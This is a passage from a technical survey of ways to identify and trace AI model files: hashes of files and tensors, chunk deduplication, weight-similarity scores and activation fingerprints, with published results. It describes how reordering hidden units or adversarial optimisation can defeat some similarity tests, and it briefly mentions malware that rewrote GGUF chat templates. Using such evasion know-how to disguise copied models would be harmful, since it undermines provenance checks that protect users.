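The program can also turn the tensor data into a universally unique identifier (UUID), which the developers suggest using as a database key. It applies SHA-1, an older hash function, to a fixed 16-byte prefix followed by all the tensor data. It then keeps the first 128 bits and overwrites six of them with values that the UUID standard requires. The UUID stays the same as long as the tensor data and their order do. The owner can write it into the file's metadata without making it wrong, because the program doesn't hash the metadata. This isn't feasible with a SHA-256 digest of the whole file, because adding the digest changes the file.

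Leaving out the metadata also lets different models share a digest. The bytes `CD 3D` represent about 0.1001 in BF16 and 1.4502 in FP16. If someone changed a tensor's label from BF16 to FP16 without changing its data, gguf-hash would give both files the same digests, although the second model would produce nonsense. gguf-hash would also miss a change of shape that keeps the numbers in the same order, such as the mix-up between `stack` and `cat`.

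In *Now that we can readily read GGUF files from Python*, KerfuffleV2 presented an experimental alternative, gguf-checksum. It sorts the file's contents before applying SHA-256, so the order of the tensors and metadata entries doesn't affect the result. It also gives separate digests for the metadata entries, the tensor descriptions and the tensor data, so someone comparing two files can see when the weights match but the metadata differs. Another of KerfuffleV2's tools, gguf-frankenstein, produces such files by joining the metadata of one model to the tensors of another.

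Separate digests would have helped with the Mir2k malware that Düzgün found on Hugging Face. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the attacker rewrote the files' chat templates two to four days after upload. If the attacker changed nothing else, the tensor digests stayed the same, and a blocklist of them would have caught the rewritten files. But a user who compared only the tensor digests with those of a clean copy would also have found a match, and might have concluded that the file was safe.

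### Hashing a safetensors file after its header

Civitai, the site for sharing image models, records six hashes for each file. Civitai's *Model versions* gives an example for an image model of about 6.9 GB. Besides a full SHA-256 digest and two other standard checksums, BLAKE3 and CRC32, the file has three short identifiers:

```
AutoV1  4748A7F6
AutoV2  A5F58EB1C3
AutoV3  22D8CB95B807
```

AutoV2 is the first ten digits of the file's SHA-256 digest, so it changes whenever the file hash does. AutoV3 is almost certainly the first twelve digits of a hash that image-model software computes for safetensors files. The software reads the 8-byte length field, skips the header and applies SHA-256 to everything after it.

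Civitai's *ModelHash* describes all six as "content hashes" but doesn't explain how to compute AutoV3. The best evidence of the method comes from Arc en Ciel, another site for image models, which treats the web interface's hash and AutoV3 as one type. It has such hashes for 15,976 files, exactly the number of safetensors files it lists, and for no files in other formats. We would expect this if the method works by skipping the safetensors header.

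In the worked example, correcting the author's name and adding the city would both leave this hash unchanged, because the 40 bytes after the header stay the same. Splitting the file would change it, since one shard has 8 bytes of weights and the other has 32. Saving an old file again can also change its AutoV3 without changing any weight, if its tensors are in a different order from the one the current safetensors library uses.

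Civitai also lets anyone look up a model by any of the six hashes, which Hugging Face does not. Civitai's bulk lookups accept only full SHA-256 digests, so a user with a folder of re-saved files would have to look up each file's AutoV3 hash separately. A failed search is ambiguous because Civitai returns the same error for an unknown file as for one whose model version it has not published.

### A hash that read too little

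AutoV1 comes from early image-generation software. The software read 64 KiB starting 1 MiB into the file, applied SHA-256 to those bytes and kept the first eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits. For the 6.9 GB model above, the hash covers about 1 byte in every 106,000.

AutoV1 is therefore very tolerant of changes, but only because it doesn't cover most of the file. Someone could replace nearly every weight in the model without changing the hash. Two models from the same source that still share the tensor at that position would have the same AutoV1, even if all their other tensors differed. A file smaller than 1 MiB has no bytes at that position, so every such file gets `e3b0c442`, the start of the SHA-256 digest of an empty message.

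A harmless edit can still change the hash. Adding the city in the worked example moved the weights by 8 bytes. In a larger model, the same edit would slightly change which bytes fall in the 64 KiB window and produce a new AutoV1 hash.

Keeping only 32 bits also makes accidental matches likely. If a digest has N possible values, the number of unrelated files needed for an even chance that at least two share one is about

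1.18 × √N.

With a 32-bit hash, the chance that at least two files share a hash reaches 50% at about 77,000 files, far fewer than a large model-sharing site holds. It reaches 50% at about 1.2 million files with the 40-bit AutoV2 hash and about 20 million with the 48-bit AutoV3 hash. AUTOMATIC, who developed a popular interface for image models, replaced the old hash in the program's training records with a different short hash.

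### What counts as content

Companies sometimes advertise a fingerprint as "content-based" without specifying which content it covers. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting* describes a security product that computes a fingerprint from a model's contents instead of its location. When a customer scans the same model on Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage and Hugging Face, the product records a single version if all three scans use the same name, but three separate models if each scan uses a different name.

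Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain how it computes the fingerprint. Ordinary file hashes are enough to recognise identical files in different places, so the company's description gives no reason to expect a match after someone re-saves or converts a model. Customers need version 1.1.0 or later of the company's software for fingerprints to be compatible across these locations.

Unlike gguf-hash, *weight-inspect* leaves out the weights and hashes only the header, tensor names, shapes and number types. A model and a further-trained version of it can have the same structural hash if their headers match, but an FP16 copy and a 4-bit copy will have different ones. The structural hash is useful for checking whether a program can load a new version of a model the same way as the old one, but it contains almost no information about what the model has learned.

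### Hashing a file in chunks

Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, also hashes parts of files, but it does not need the tensors' locations. It cuts each file into chunks and stores identical chunks only once.

Xet splits files using content-defined chunking. It slides a small window along the file, computes a simple hash of the bytes in the window at each position, and ends a chunk wherever that hash fits a chosen pattern. If the pattern is sixteen zero bits, for example, this happens about once every 65,536 bytes. If Xet cut the file every 64 KiB instead, an 8-byte insertion near the start would shift the contents of every later piece by 8 bytes and change all their hashes.

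Each chunk boundary depends on the bytes around it, so most boundaries move with the data. An edit to the header changes the first chunk and perhaps a few more, but later chunks keep their contents and hashes. Most chunks inside large tensors also stay the same when someone reorders or reshards the tensors. Xet can therefore store a re-saved model using little extra space, even if its file hash is different.

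Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, compared chunking with hashing whole tensors. One test used 191 GB of GGUF copies of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. Hugging Face's system had reduced the copies to 97 GB, while the researchers' own chunking program and their tensor hashing each reduced them to 93 GB. The copies probably shared so much data because different quantization recipes often store some tensors in the same way.

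Tensor hashing was much faster than chunk hashing and needed a much smaller index. A sample of 1,742 models required about 452,000 tensor hashes and 222 million chunk hashes, nearly 500 times as many. The researchers' program processed 1,350 MB per second with tensor hashes and 52 MB per second with chunk hashes. At those speeds, a 16 GB model would take about 12 seconds with tensor hashes and about 5 minutes with chunk hashes. The researchers estimated that an index of all the models on Hugging Face would take up 61 GB for tensors and about 30 TB for chunks.

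Chunking has an advantage over hashing whole tensors when only part of a tensor changes. People who adapt a language model sometimes add new tokens to its vocabulary, which adds rows to the input embeddings. The tensor then has a new hash, although most of its rows are the same. Wang and colleagues found that chunking could still match many of the old rows.

### What each identifier survives

In the table below, "yes" means the identifier stays the same. A metadata edit changes only descriptive text, such as the author's name, and one-bit noise flips the lowest bit of a single weight. The next part explains the canonical form in the last row.

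| Identifier | Metadata edit | Reordered tensors | Resharding | Number-type cast | Quantization | One-bit noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File hash | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AutoV1 | Only if the data don't move | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Usually |
| AutoV3 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| gguf-hash, whole model | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| gguf-hash, each tensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for tensors that keep their type | Only for tensors left unquantized | For all tensors but one |
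| gguf-checksum, tensor data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Xet chunks | For nearly all chunks | For most chunks | For most chunks | For few or none | For few or none | For nearly all chunks |
| Canonical form in FP32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the cast is exact | No | No |

Flipping the lowest bit of every weight, instead of just one, would defeat every method in the table.

Matching the hashes of small, unquantized tensors could link many quantized GGUF files to one source. llama.cpp requires most one-dimensional tensors to be in FP32, so it normally leaves a model's normalisation tensors unquantized. A Q8_0 copy and a Q4_K_M copy of Qwen2.5 should therefore contain the same 14,336 bytes for the first layer's normalisation, whichever importance matrix their publishers used.

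A match between normalisation tensors would not always identify the exact model. Some training methods update only the large matrices, so a further-trained model can keep the normalisation tensors of its source. Many of these tensors are also all ones before training, so two models in which they never changed would match even if the models had nothing else in common.

### A canonical form

A more ambitious approach is to convert every file to one agreed form before hashing it. Programmers call this a canonical form. For model weights, the procedure could look like this:

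1. Give each tensor a standard name, and undo any changes a converter made to its layout, such as reordering rows or merging matrices.
2. Convert every weight to little-endian FP32.
3. Hash each tensor's standard name, shape and data together.
4. Sort the digests by tensor name and hash the sorted list.

The worked example passes this test because the original file, the one with the corrected name and the one with the added city contain the same two tensors, so all three have the same canonical digest. The two shards also have this digest when processed together. A PyTorch checkpoint or an FP32 GGUF file with the same weights matches too, once the first step has restored the tensor names.

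The hash also stays the same after an exact cast, because the second step gives equal weights the same FP32 bytes whatever type they were stored in. Including names and shapes in the third step prevents the mistakes that gguf-hash can make when a label or shape changes.

The first step takes the most work, because someone has to write and maintain rules for every architecture and converter, including rules for tensors that a converter leaves out or stores twice. Converter bugs can also defeat these rules. For example, the NVFP4 GGUF files made before the fix described earlier don't have their query and key rows in llama.cpp's order. A program that assumed they did would scramble those rows and produce a different digest.

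Lossy casts are a harder problem. An FP32 model and its rounded BF16 copy have different canonical digests, because converting the copy back to FP32 doesn't restore the lost digits.

Rounding every weight to BF16 before hashing would fix this case, because the FP32 original would round to the same numbers as the copy. But it would not reliably match an FP16 copy. For example, a weight of 0.06275 rounds directly to 0.06298828125 in BF16. Converting it to FP16 first gives 0.062744140625, which is exactly halfway between the BF16 numbers 0.0625 and 0.06298828125, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 0.0625.

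This happens often. Where both types have their full precision, neighbouring BF16 numbers are eight FP16 steps apart. Weights within half an FP16 step of the midpoint first round to the midpoint, and the tie rule then rounds half of them the wrong way. The wrongly rounded weights span half a step out of every eight, or about 1 weight in 16. Even a tensor with eight weights would have about a 40% chance of a mismatch, and a real matrix would almost never match.

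Coarser rounding doesn't solve the problem. Every rounding rule has boundaries, and a small change can push a weight across one. If only one weight in a million crossed a boundary, 8,000 weights would still change in a model with 8 billion, and one is enough to change the digest. Very coarse rounding would also erase differences between related models, just as quantization can erase the changes made by unlearning.

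The canonical form can't match a quantized copy to its original, because their decoded weights differ. It can still match the quantized copy to an exact FP32 expansion of that copy, since both hold the same decoded weights.

Some function-preserving rewrites are easier to handle. In the earlier block with two hidden units, sorting the rows of W1 by their first number and reordering the entries of W2 to match would make the original and reordered versions identical. A similar rule could undo rescaling by powers of two. It would multiply each row of W1 by the power of two that brings its largest magnitude to at least 1 but less than 2, then divide the matching weight in W2 by the same factor. The original row (1, 2) would become (0.5, 1), and its weight in W2 would go from 4 to 8. The rescaled row (2, 4) would also become (0.5, 1), and its weight in W2 would go from 2 to 8.

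These rules are exact, but they have to fit each architecture. Rotations are more difficult because they usually require rounding. Undoing the rotations in two copies of a model could give almost the same weights but different digests. Comparing the copies requires measuring how close their weights are, which a hash cannot do.

### What exact matching catches

People often copy models without changing them, and ordinary file hashes are very good at finding those copies. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues examined the model files in Hugging Face's public repositories and found that 1,182,818 of 5,688,779 files, or 21%, were exact duplicates. About a third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate. Many came from users re-uploading popular models.

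Removing the duplicates would have saved only 8.2% of the storage, or 0.97 of 11.89 petabytes, because the duplicates averaged about 0.8 GB, while the average file was about 2.1 GB.

Hashing smaller pieces of a file finds more duplicate data. In the sample of 1,742 models from five families, including Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing duplicate files saved 3.8% of the space, removing duplicate tensors saved 11.1%, and removing duplicate chunks saved 12.1%. Most of the data therefore had no exact copy elsewhere in the sample, even though many of the models shared an ancestor. Further training usually changes a tensor at least slightly, and changing even one weight changes the tensor's hash. Wang and colleagues used bit distance, a measure of similarity, to find relationships that exact hashes miss.

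An earlier study found even less duplication. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analysed 900 models they had downloaded in 2022. Exact copies of layers, which in this study roughly correspond to tensors, made up 5.72% of the storage.

Their results also show why a matching tensor can be weak evidence of a shared origin. Duplicates made up 5.4% of the data in FP32 layers but more than 96% in the two integer types they examined. The integer layers were probably mostly tables that software creates identically for many models, such as lists of token positions. Counting every matching tensor equally could make two unrelated models with the same architecture appear to share an origin.

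File hashes can be especially useful after an attack. On 29 November 2026, Cornelißen checked whether any of the malicious models from Düzgün's scan were available elsewhere. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but one of the files was still on Ollama, a platform for downloading and running models locally. Ollama listed it as `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`, a name none of the Hugging Face repositories had used, and showed 173 downloads.

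Cornelißen confirmed the match without downloading the model, because Ollama publishes a manifest with the SHA-256 digest of each model file. The digest in the manifest was identical to the one in Düzgün's report. This showed that the two platforms had the same file, including its malicious chat template, whereas the names alone could only have raised suspicion.

A tensor hash would have been worse for this search. The attack was in the template, so a harmless file with the same weights would also have matched. The file hash found the malicious model only because the attacker had uploaded it to Ollama without changing a single byte.

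## Comparing weights by similarity

A tensor hash changes if a single weight changes. A hash that stayed the same whenever two sets of weights were close enough would have to be the same for every model of the same shape, so a platform could not use it to look models up in a simple list.

### Why no hash can tolerate every small change

If an identifier is equal for any two sets of weights within some small distance of each other, it must be equal for any two models whose tensors have the same shapes, even unrelated ones. Moving every weight of a model A slightly towards its counterpart in an unrelated model B gives a new model within the allowed distance, so it has A's identifier. Enough of these small steps reach B, and each step keeps the identifier the same, so A and B have the same identifier.

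The chain can be short. The noise of 0.003 described earlier moves Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of about 251. If two unrelated models of that size both have normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, they are about 2,370 apart, so ten steps would connect them. Many of the models along the way would write nonsense, but this doesn't affect the argument because a program could still hash their files.

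Rounding the weights before hashing would still miss some close pairs, as it did with the canonical form.

A tolerant test therefore needs a measure of distance between two models and a maximum distance that counts as a match. Matching is not transitive. If three models lie in a line at 0, 8 and 16 and the threshold is 10, the middle one matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. A moderator who lists the model at 0 will catch the one at 8 and miss the one at 16. Adding every match to the list would catch the model at 16 too, but repeating this could eventually add unrelated models.

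Platforms that look for copies of known images face the same problem. A perceptual hash usually changes by only a few bits when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so the platform counts the bits that differ between two hashes and treats a count below a threshold as a match.

### Counting the bits that differ

The bit distance that Wang and colleagues used to find related models is the average number of differing bits per weight:

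D(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ H(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights, and H is the number of bits that differ between a weight in A and its counterpart in B. The two models must have the same tensor shapes, number type and tensor order.

This measure is rough for a single weight. In BF16, 0.14 rounds to 0.1396484375, whose fraction bits are 0001111. The next larger BF16 number has the fraction bits 0010000, so the smallest increase flips five bits, while the smallest decrease flips one. Averaging over billions of weights smooths out these differences.

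Wang and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of 311 models from four families: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When they linked pairs whose distance was below a threshold, models from the same family formed dense groups, with few links between groups. Within a family, most of the differing bits were low-order fraction bits, and sign bits almost never differed. Between families, nearly all bit positions differed about equally often.

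To choose the threshold, the researchers simulated fine-tuning by drawing 100,000 weights from a bell curve and adding random changes of realistic sizes. The expected distance between related models went up to 6, and unrelated models were more than 6 apart. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they counted as separate families, were only about 4 apart, so the researchers set the threshold at 4. This classified 93.5% of pairs correctly.

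That threshold will miss some heavily fine-tuned models, because much of the expected range for related models lies above it. Whether it should separate Llama 3 from Llama 3.1 depends on the purpose. A distance so far below 6 suggests the two share some inherited weights, so someone tracing origins might want them to match.

### Sketches small enough to store

Computing an exact bit distance requires reading both models in full, which is too slow for searching millions of them. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut called TensorSketch, which condenses each tensor to 8 KB.

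A sketch is a table with two rows of 1,024 counters, all starting at zero. For every bit in the tensor that equals 1, a hash of the bit's position picks a counter in each row and a sign, and the program adds or subtracts 1. To compare two tensors, the program subtracts one table from the other, adds up the squares in each row and averages the two sums.

Bits that the tensors share cancel out, and each differing bit adds +1 or −1 to some counter. If three bits differ and fall in separate counters, the sum of squares is 3. If two of them fall in the same counter, they add up to ±2 or cancel to 0, so the sum of squares is 5 or 1. These average 3, so the estimate is right on average. With tables of this size, its typical error is about 3%.

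In tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, comparing sketches gave the same closest tensor as exact bit distance essentially every time. Each lookup read 8 KB instead of about 35 MB and was up to 20,082 times faster. The sketches for 2,890 models took 6.08 GB. At that rate, sketches for all of Hugging Face would need about 7 TB, or probably less, because many repositories hold small models.

Lan and colleagues built TensorSketch to compress models by storing only their differences from similar ones, but they didn't test it for deciding whether two models are related. A search always returns a closest tensor, even when nothing in the collection is related. The closest tensor also may not come from the model's direct ancestor. For four tensors from one instruction-tuned Qwen model, the best matches were in four different models.

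Bit distance and TensorSketch both depend on each weight's position, so if someone reorders a layer's hidden units, its matrices will look almost unrelated to the originals.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats all the weights of a model as one long list and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared weights. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. Noise of 0.003 on weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 lowers the result only to about 0.99.

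Thakur and Khoury tested cosine similarity on 52 pairs of small neural networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights. The related pairs included models matched with their own fine-tuned, quantized or pruned versions (pruning sets some weights to zero). The unrelated pairs included distilled models, which start from fresh random weights and learn to imitate another model's outputs. Every related pair scored higher than any unrelated pair.

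Cosine similarity is much less reliable when someone reorders the hidden units. In the small block used earlier, W1 has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). Swapping the two hidden units swaps these rows without changing the function the block computes, but the new matrix has a cosine similarity of only 2/15, or about 0.13, with the original.

### Decoding and aligning quantized files

A program can't directly compare a quantized file with its original, because the weight that a stored code represents depends on the scale of its block. The code 2 represents 0.125 in a block with a scale of 0.0625, but 0.25 in a block with a scale of 0.125. The program has to decode the weights and convert both models to the same number type before comparing them.

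Comparing files by bit distance requires the same number type, even when the files are unquantized. The weight 0.10009765625 has the same value in BF16 and FP16, but 7 of its 16 bits differ. Bit distance could therefore make a model and an exact conversion of it look unrelated.

The program also has to undo the converter's changes to names and layout, such as llama.cpp's reordering of the query and key rows in Llama models. In an attention head with 128 rows, only the first and last stay in place. If the program didn't undo the reordering, the cosine similarity between an original query matrix and its converted copy would be about 2/128, or 0.016. Query and key matrices hold about 16% of Llama 2 7B's weights, so the score for the whole model would fall to roughly 0.84 even if every weight kept its value.

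Rounding causes the remaining difference, and its effect depends on the measure. Q4_0 changed the earlier block of 0.12, −0.50, 0.31 and 0.07 to 0.125, −0.50, 0.3125 and 0.0625. The cosine similarity between the two blocks is 0.9999, but in BF16 the weights differ by an average of 4.5 bits (8, 0, 6 and 4), which is above Wang and colleagues' threshold of 4. Four weights are too few to predict the distance for a real file, but they show that a threshold chosen for fine-tuned models may not suit quantized ones.

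For a whole matrix of weights that follow a bell curve, Q4_0 should give a cosine similarity of about 0.996. Ordinary 4-bit rounding therefore lowers this score only slightly once a program has decoded and aligned the file.

### Centered residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's own score avoids the problem of reordered hidden units by multiplying matrices together before comparing them. It applies to models with residual blocks, which add their output to their input, as nearly all current language models do. For a block whose input matrix is W_in and whose output matrix is W_out, the method computes

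M = W_out W_in

and leaves out the activation function between them. Reordering the hidden units moves the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so the product stays the same. Rescaling also cancels out. In the earlier block with two hidden units, the product is 4 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, −1) = (19, 3). The reordered version has the same two terms in the opposite order, and the rescaled version gives 2 × (2, 4) + 5 × (3, −1), which is also (19, 3).

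A residual block has as many outputs as inputs, so M is square. Training tends to produce a similar pattern along its diagonal even in unrelated models, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry. If M has the rows (−5, 1) and (2, −3), the diagonal's average is −4, and the rows become (−1, 1) and (2, 1). In the tests on language models, this step cut the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

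The remaining numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are the block's centered residual signature. A program pairs up the blocks of the two models, computes the cosine similarity of each pair of signatures and averages the results to get a score. Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than the reference model's score with any of a set of independently trained models.

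The language models with about 30 million weights gave these scores:

| Model compared with the reference | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 8-bit or 6-bit copy | 0.999 |
| Copy with a small fine-tuning update merged in | 0.998 |
| Copy trained for one more pass through its data | 0.980 |
| Copy with 30% to 70% of its weights pruned | 0.937 |
| Distilled model | 0.002 |
| Independently trained model | 0.003 |

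The lowest score for any related model was 0.855, after 70% pruning, and the highest for any unrelated model was 0.004. All quantized copies of the small networks, including the 4-bit ones, scored at least 0.97.

Public models based on Llama 2 7B also scored far higher than independently trained ones. The chat version scored 0.995, and Vicuna, a chat model from another group, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The highest score among seven independently trained models was 0.0004, for OpenLLaMA. The paper's text gives all seven scores as below 0.00005, which conflicts with its table, but either figure is far below CodeLlama's score.

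In their reordering test, mentioned earlier, Thakur and Khoury compared fine-tuned versions of four public models with their base models before and after the change:

| Base model | Drop in cosine similarity | Change in residual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.993 | Less than 0.0000001 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.949 | Less than 0.0000001 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.934 | Less than 0.0000001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.948 | Less than 0.0000001 |

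Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so after these drops it was at most 0.066 in every case. Two pairs of unrelated models scored higher, at 0.089 and 0.158, without any reordering. No threshold could therefore have matched the reordered models to their base models without also matching the unrelated pairs.

The residual score can only compare models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which of two related models came first. It also changes when the residual stream is rotated, so it would miss a copy that someone made by absorbing the normalisation scales and then rotating the residual stream, as described earlier.

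Deliberate changes to the weights can also lower the similarity score. In a test on small networks, an optimiser reduced the score to the level of an unrelated model while increasing the network's error by only 1.5%. Getting the score reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. These figures may not carry over to large language models.

### Spectral fingerprints

Most of these scores can't compare models with different numbers of layers. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) proposes one that can, called Trace. It measures the overall size of each weight matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. These values make up the matrix's spectrum, hence the term "spectral fingerprint".

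The method lists the sizes of one kind of matrix, such as the query matrices, from the first layer to the last. If the models have different numbers of layers, it stretches the shorter list by interpolation. For example, sizes of 10, 14 and 12 in a three-layer model become 10, 12, 14, 13 and 12 for comparison with a five-layer model. If the five-layer model's sizes are 20, 24, 28, 26 and 24, the correlation between the lists is 1, because both rise and fall in the same way. The final score averages the correlations for seven kinds of matrix.

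Chen and colleagues list 57 pairs of models. They describe their test set as more than 110 pairs, but half of those are copies of the same pairs with a little noise added.

| Relationship | Pairs | Range of Trace scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent origins | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Different sizes in one series | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| Same base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

The score separated models with the same base from all the others. It was worse at distinguishing models in the same series from independent models. A randomly chosen pair from one series scored higher than a randomly chosen independent pair 85% of the time.

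Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 8 or 4 bits left its Trace score at 1.000, as did pruning 10% to 30% of the weights. Reordering hidden units shouldn't affect the score either, because it doesn't change the sum of squares. But adding noise lowered the score for two sizes of Gemma from 0.617 to 0.029, which contradicts the paper's claim that the scores are stable. The paper describes the noise as having a standard deviation of 0.0001, which would change the sum of squares by only about 0.0025% in a matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the drop may come from an error in the experiment.

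AWM, an earlier method from 2025 that compares attention matrices, gave most pairs from the same series scores close to zero. Chen and colleagues count this as a weakness, but if a company trains a small and a large model separately, neither is a copy of the other, and a low score is correct for tracing copies. One pair, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, did score high, at 0.67, which suggests that Mixtral reused some of Mistral's weights.

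HuRef, a 2024 method that compares products of attention matrices, scored 26 of the 27 independent pairs below 0.1. The exception was Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, at 0.385. That is still far below the scores of at least 0.996 for models with the same base, but a threshold chosen from a few typical pairs can fail on an unusual one.

Trace can't distinguish between models that share a base, so Chen and colleagues add a more sensitive score, subspace alignment. For each matrix, it takes each model's 256 output directions with the largest singular values and measures the angles between the two sets. It uses the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst-aligned layers, then averages over the kinds of matrix.

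This score fell steadily with more fine-tuning. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of one dataset scored 0.976, 0.935, 0.903 and 0.889 against the original. Quantization also lowered the score, to 0.947 at 8 bits and 0.357 at 4 bits. The official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.823 against its base, so by this measure it is much closer to the base than the base's 4-bit copy is.

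### Testing for independent training

Another approach is to calculate how likely a similarity at least as strong as the one observed would be if the two models had started from separate random weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability, called a p-value, in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

Their test uses the order of the hidden units, which is arbitrary when training starts. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's order, but the orders in two independent models are unrelated. For each layer, the test compares every row of one model's matrix with every row of the other's and finds the best one-to-one matching. It then checks whether each row is matched with the row in the same position. With four hidden units, independent models would produce that matching 1 time in 24. With thousands of units, even partial agreement is extremely unlikely by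 chance.

Setting the test's threshold does not require a collection of unrelated models, because the probability follows from the symmetry of ordinary training methods. The probability would not hold for a training method that treated hidden units differently according to their position.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the comparisons with Llama 2 7B that they report in detail, the p-values for related models were at or below about 10^−308, roughly the smallest number their software could represent at full precision. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

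The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights to see whether similar training could be mistaken for shared ancestry. The p-values showed no evidence of a relationship at any of four stages of training.

Raw distance between weights can be less reliable. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. They made the distance usable as a test by comparing it with the distances for 99 randomly reordered copies of one model. For the related pairs, the real distance was smaller than all 99, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with that many copies.

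These tests rely on the order of the hidden units, so reordering the units in one model defeats them. Zhu and colleagues' other test matches hidden units by their activations, and it still works after reordering or changes of dimension.

### What each score survives

| Score | Quantization, after decoding | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Reordered hidden units | Different depth or width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
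| Bit distance | Not tested | Often, but misses heavily tuned models | Not tested | No | No |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Residual signatures | Yes | Yes, but weaker after long training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the 30% tested | Yes | Can compare, but often can't identify a series |
| Zhu's test on weights | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | No | No |

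TensorSketch is missing from the table because it estimates bit distance and shares its limits.

### False matches in a large collection

A similarity test with a low error rate can still produce many wrong matches in a large collection. Düzgün's malware scan in November covered 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face. If a similarity test wrongly matched one unrelated repository in 10,000, checking a single listed model against all of them would produce about 327 wrong matches. Checking 100 listed models would produce about 32,700.

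How much this matters depends on the number of real copies. If the listed model is popular and has 300 copies, and the test finds them all, 300 of the 627 flags are right, or 48%. If it has five copies, only 1.5% of the flags are right. The models that platforms remove are often obscure, so the second case may be more typical.

Checking only models of the same shape would reduce the number of comparisons, but it would remove the easiest ones and still leave many models with the same architecture to compare.

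None of the test sets is large enough to show directly that a score has an error rate as low as one in 10,000. If a test makes no false matches in n independent comparisons, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 comparisons. Trace separated models with the same base from 37 other pairs, so its false-match rate could be as high as 8%. The residual score on Llama 2 was tested on seven unrelated models, so its rate could be as high as 35%. Nobody has measured the true rates, but they are probably far lower, given how wide the gaps were.

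Zhu and colleagues' test on weights has a mathematically proven error rate, which is a big advantage here. A platform could require a p-value below 10^−10 and expect about 0.0003 wrong flags for each listed model it compares with all of Hugging Face. The related models in their detailed results would still fall well below that threshold. But the test misses models whose hidden units someone has reordered.

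The harm from a wrong match also depends on the use. Wang and colleagues use bit distance to choose which models to compress together, so a wrong match wastes a little disk space. An accuracy of 93.5% is fine for that purpose but would be unacceptable for automatically removing people's models.

Correct matches can also cause problems. If a platform lists a harmful fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a test for shared ancestry should correctly match it with the original Llama 2 and thousands of harmless models based on it. A stricter threshold may not separate these models from copies of the harmful version. 4-bit rounding changed Chen and colleagues' most sensitive score more than official instruction tuning did, so a threshold loose enough to match 4-bit copies could also match different models with the same base.

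## Identifying a model by its activations or outputs

A program can run two models on the same inputs and compare their activations or generated text instead of their weights. An identifier computed this way is a behavioural fingerprint. It doesn't depend on a file's format, tensor names or layout, because software has to interpret all of these before it can run the model.

### Comparing activations

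*REEF* (2024) gives two models the same 200 statements from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each statement, it records each model's layer 18 activations for the last token, which are 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B.

The lists from two models can't be compared number by number, because the models may order their units differently or have different widths. The method therefore first compares the statements with each other inside each model. After subtracting each unit's average, it builds a 200-by-200 table showing how similar the activations are for every pair of statements. If K and L are the two models' tables, the score is

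CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This score, centered kernel alignment, is 1 if the tables are proportional. Reordering a model's units doesn't change its table, so the score stays the same.

In the original tests, several models derived from Llama 2 7B, including a 4-bit copy, scored an average of 0.96 against it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma scored 0.996 despite its long further training.

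In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to seven model families and found a much smaller gap. Every unrelated pair scored above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the method didn't reject any of them.

Part of the problem is the formula, which can give a high score even when the activations are random. Each statement still resembles itself far more than it resembles any other, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and look alike. With n statements and d units, the expected score for random activations is about d/(d + n). For 200 statements and 8,192 units, this is 0.976, which is what Tang and colleagues measured for random numbers. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

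The correction helped less with real models. Seven unrelated models still scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.46 after the researchers replaced their weights with random ones. Models trained on similar text probably learn to group statements in similar ways.

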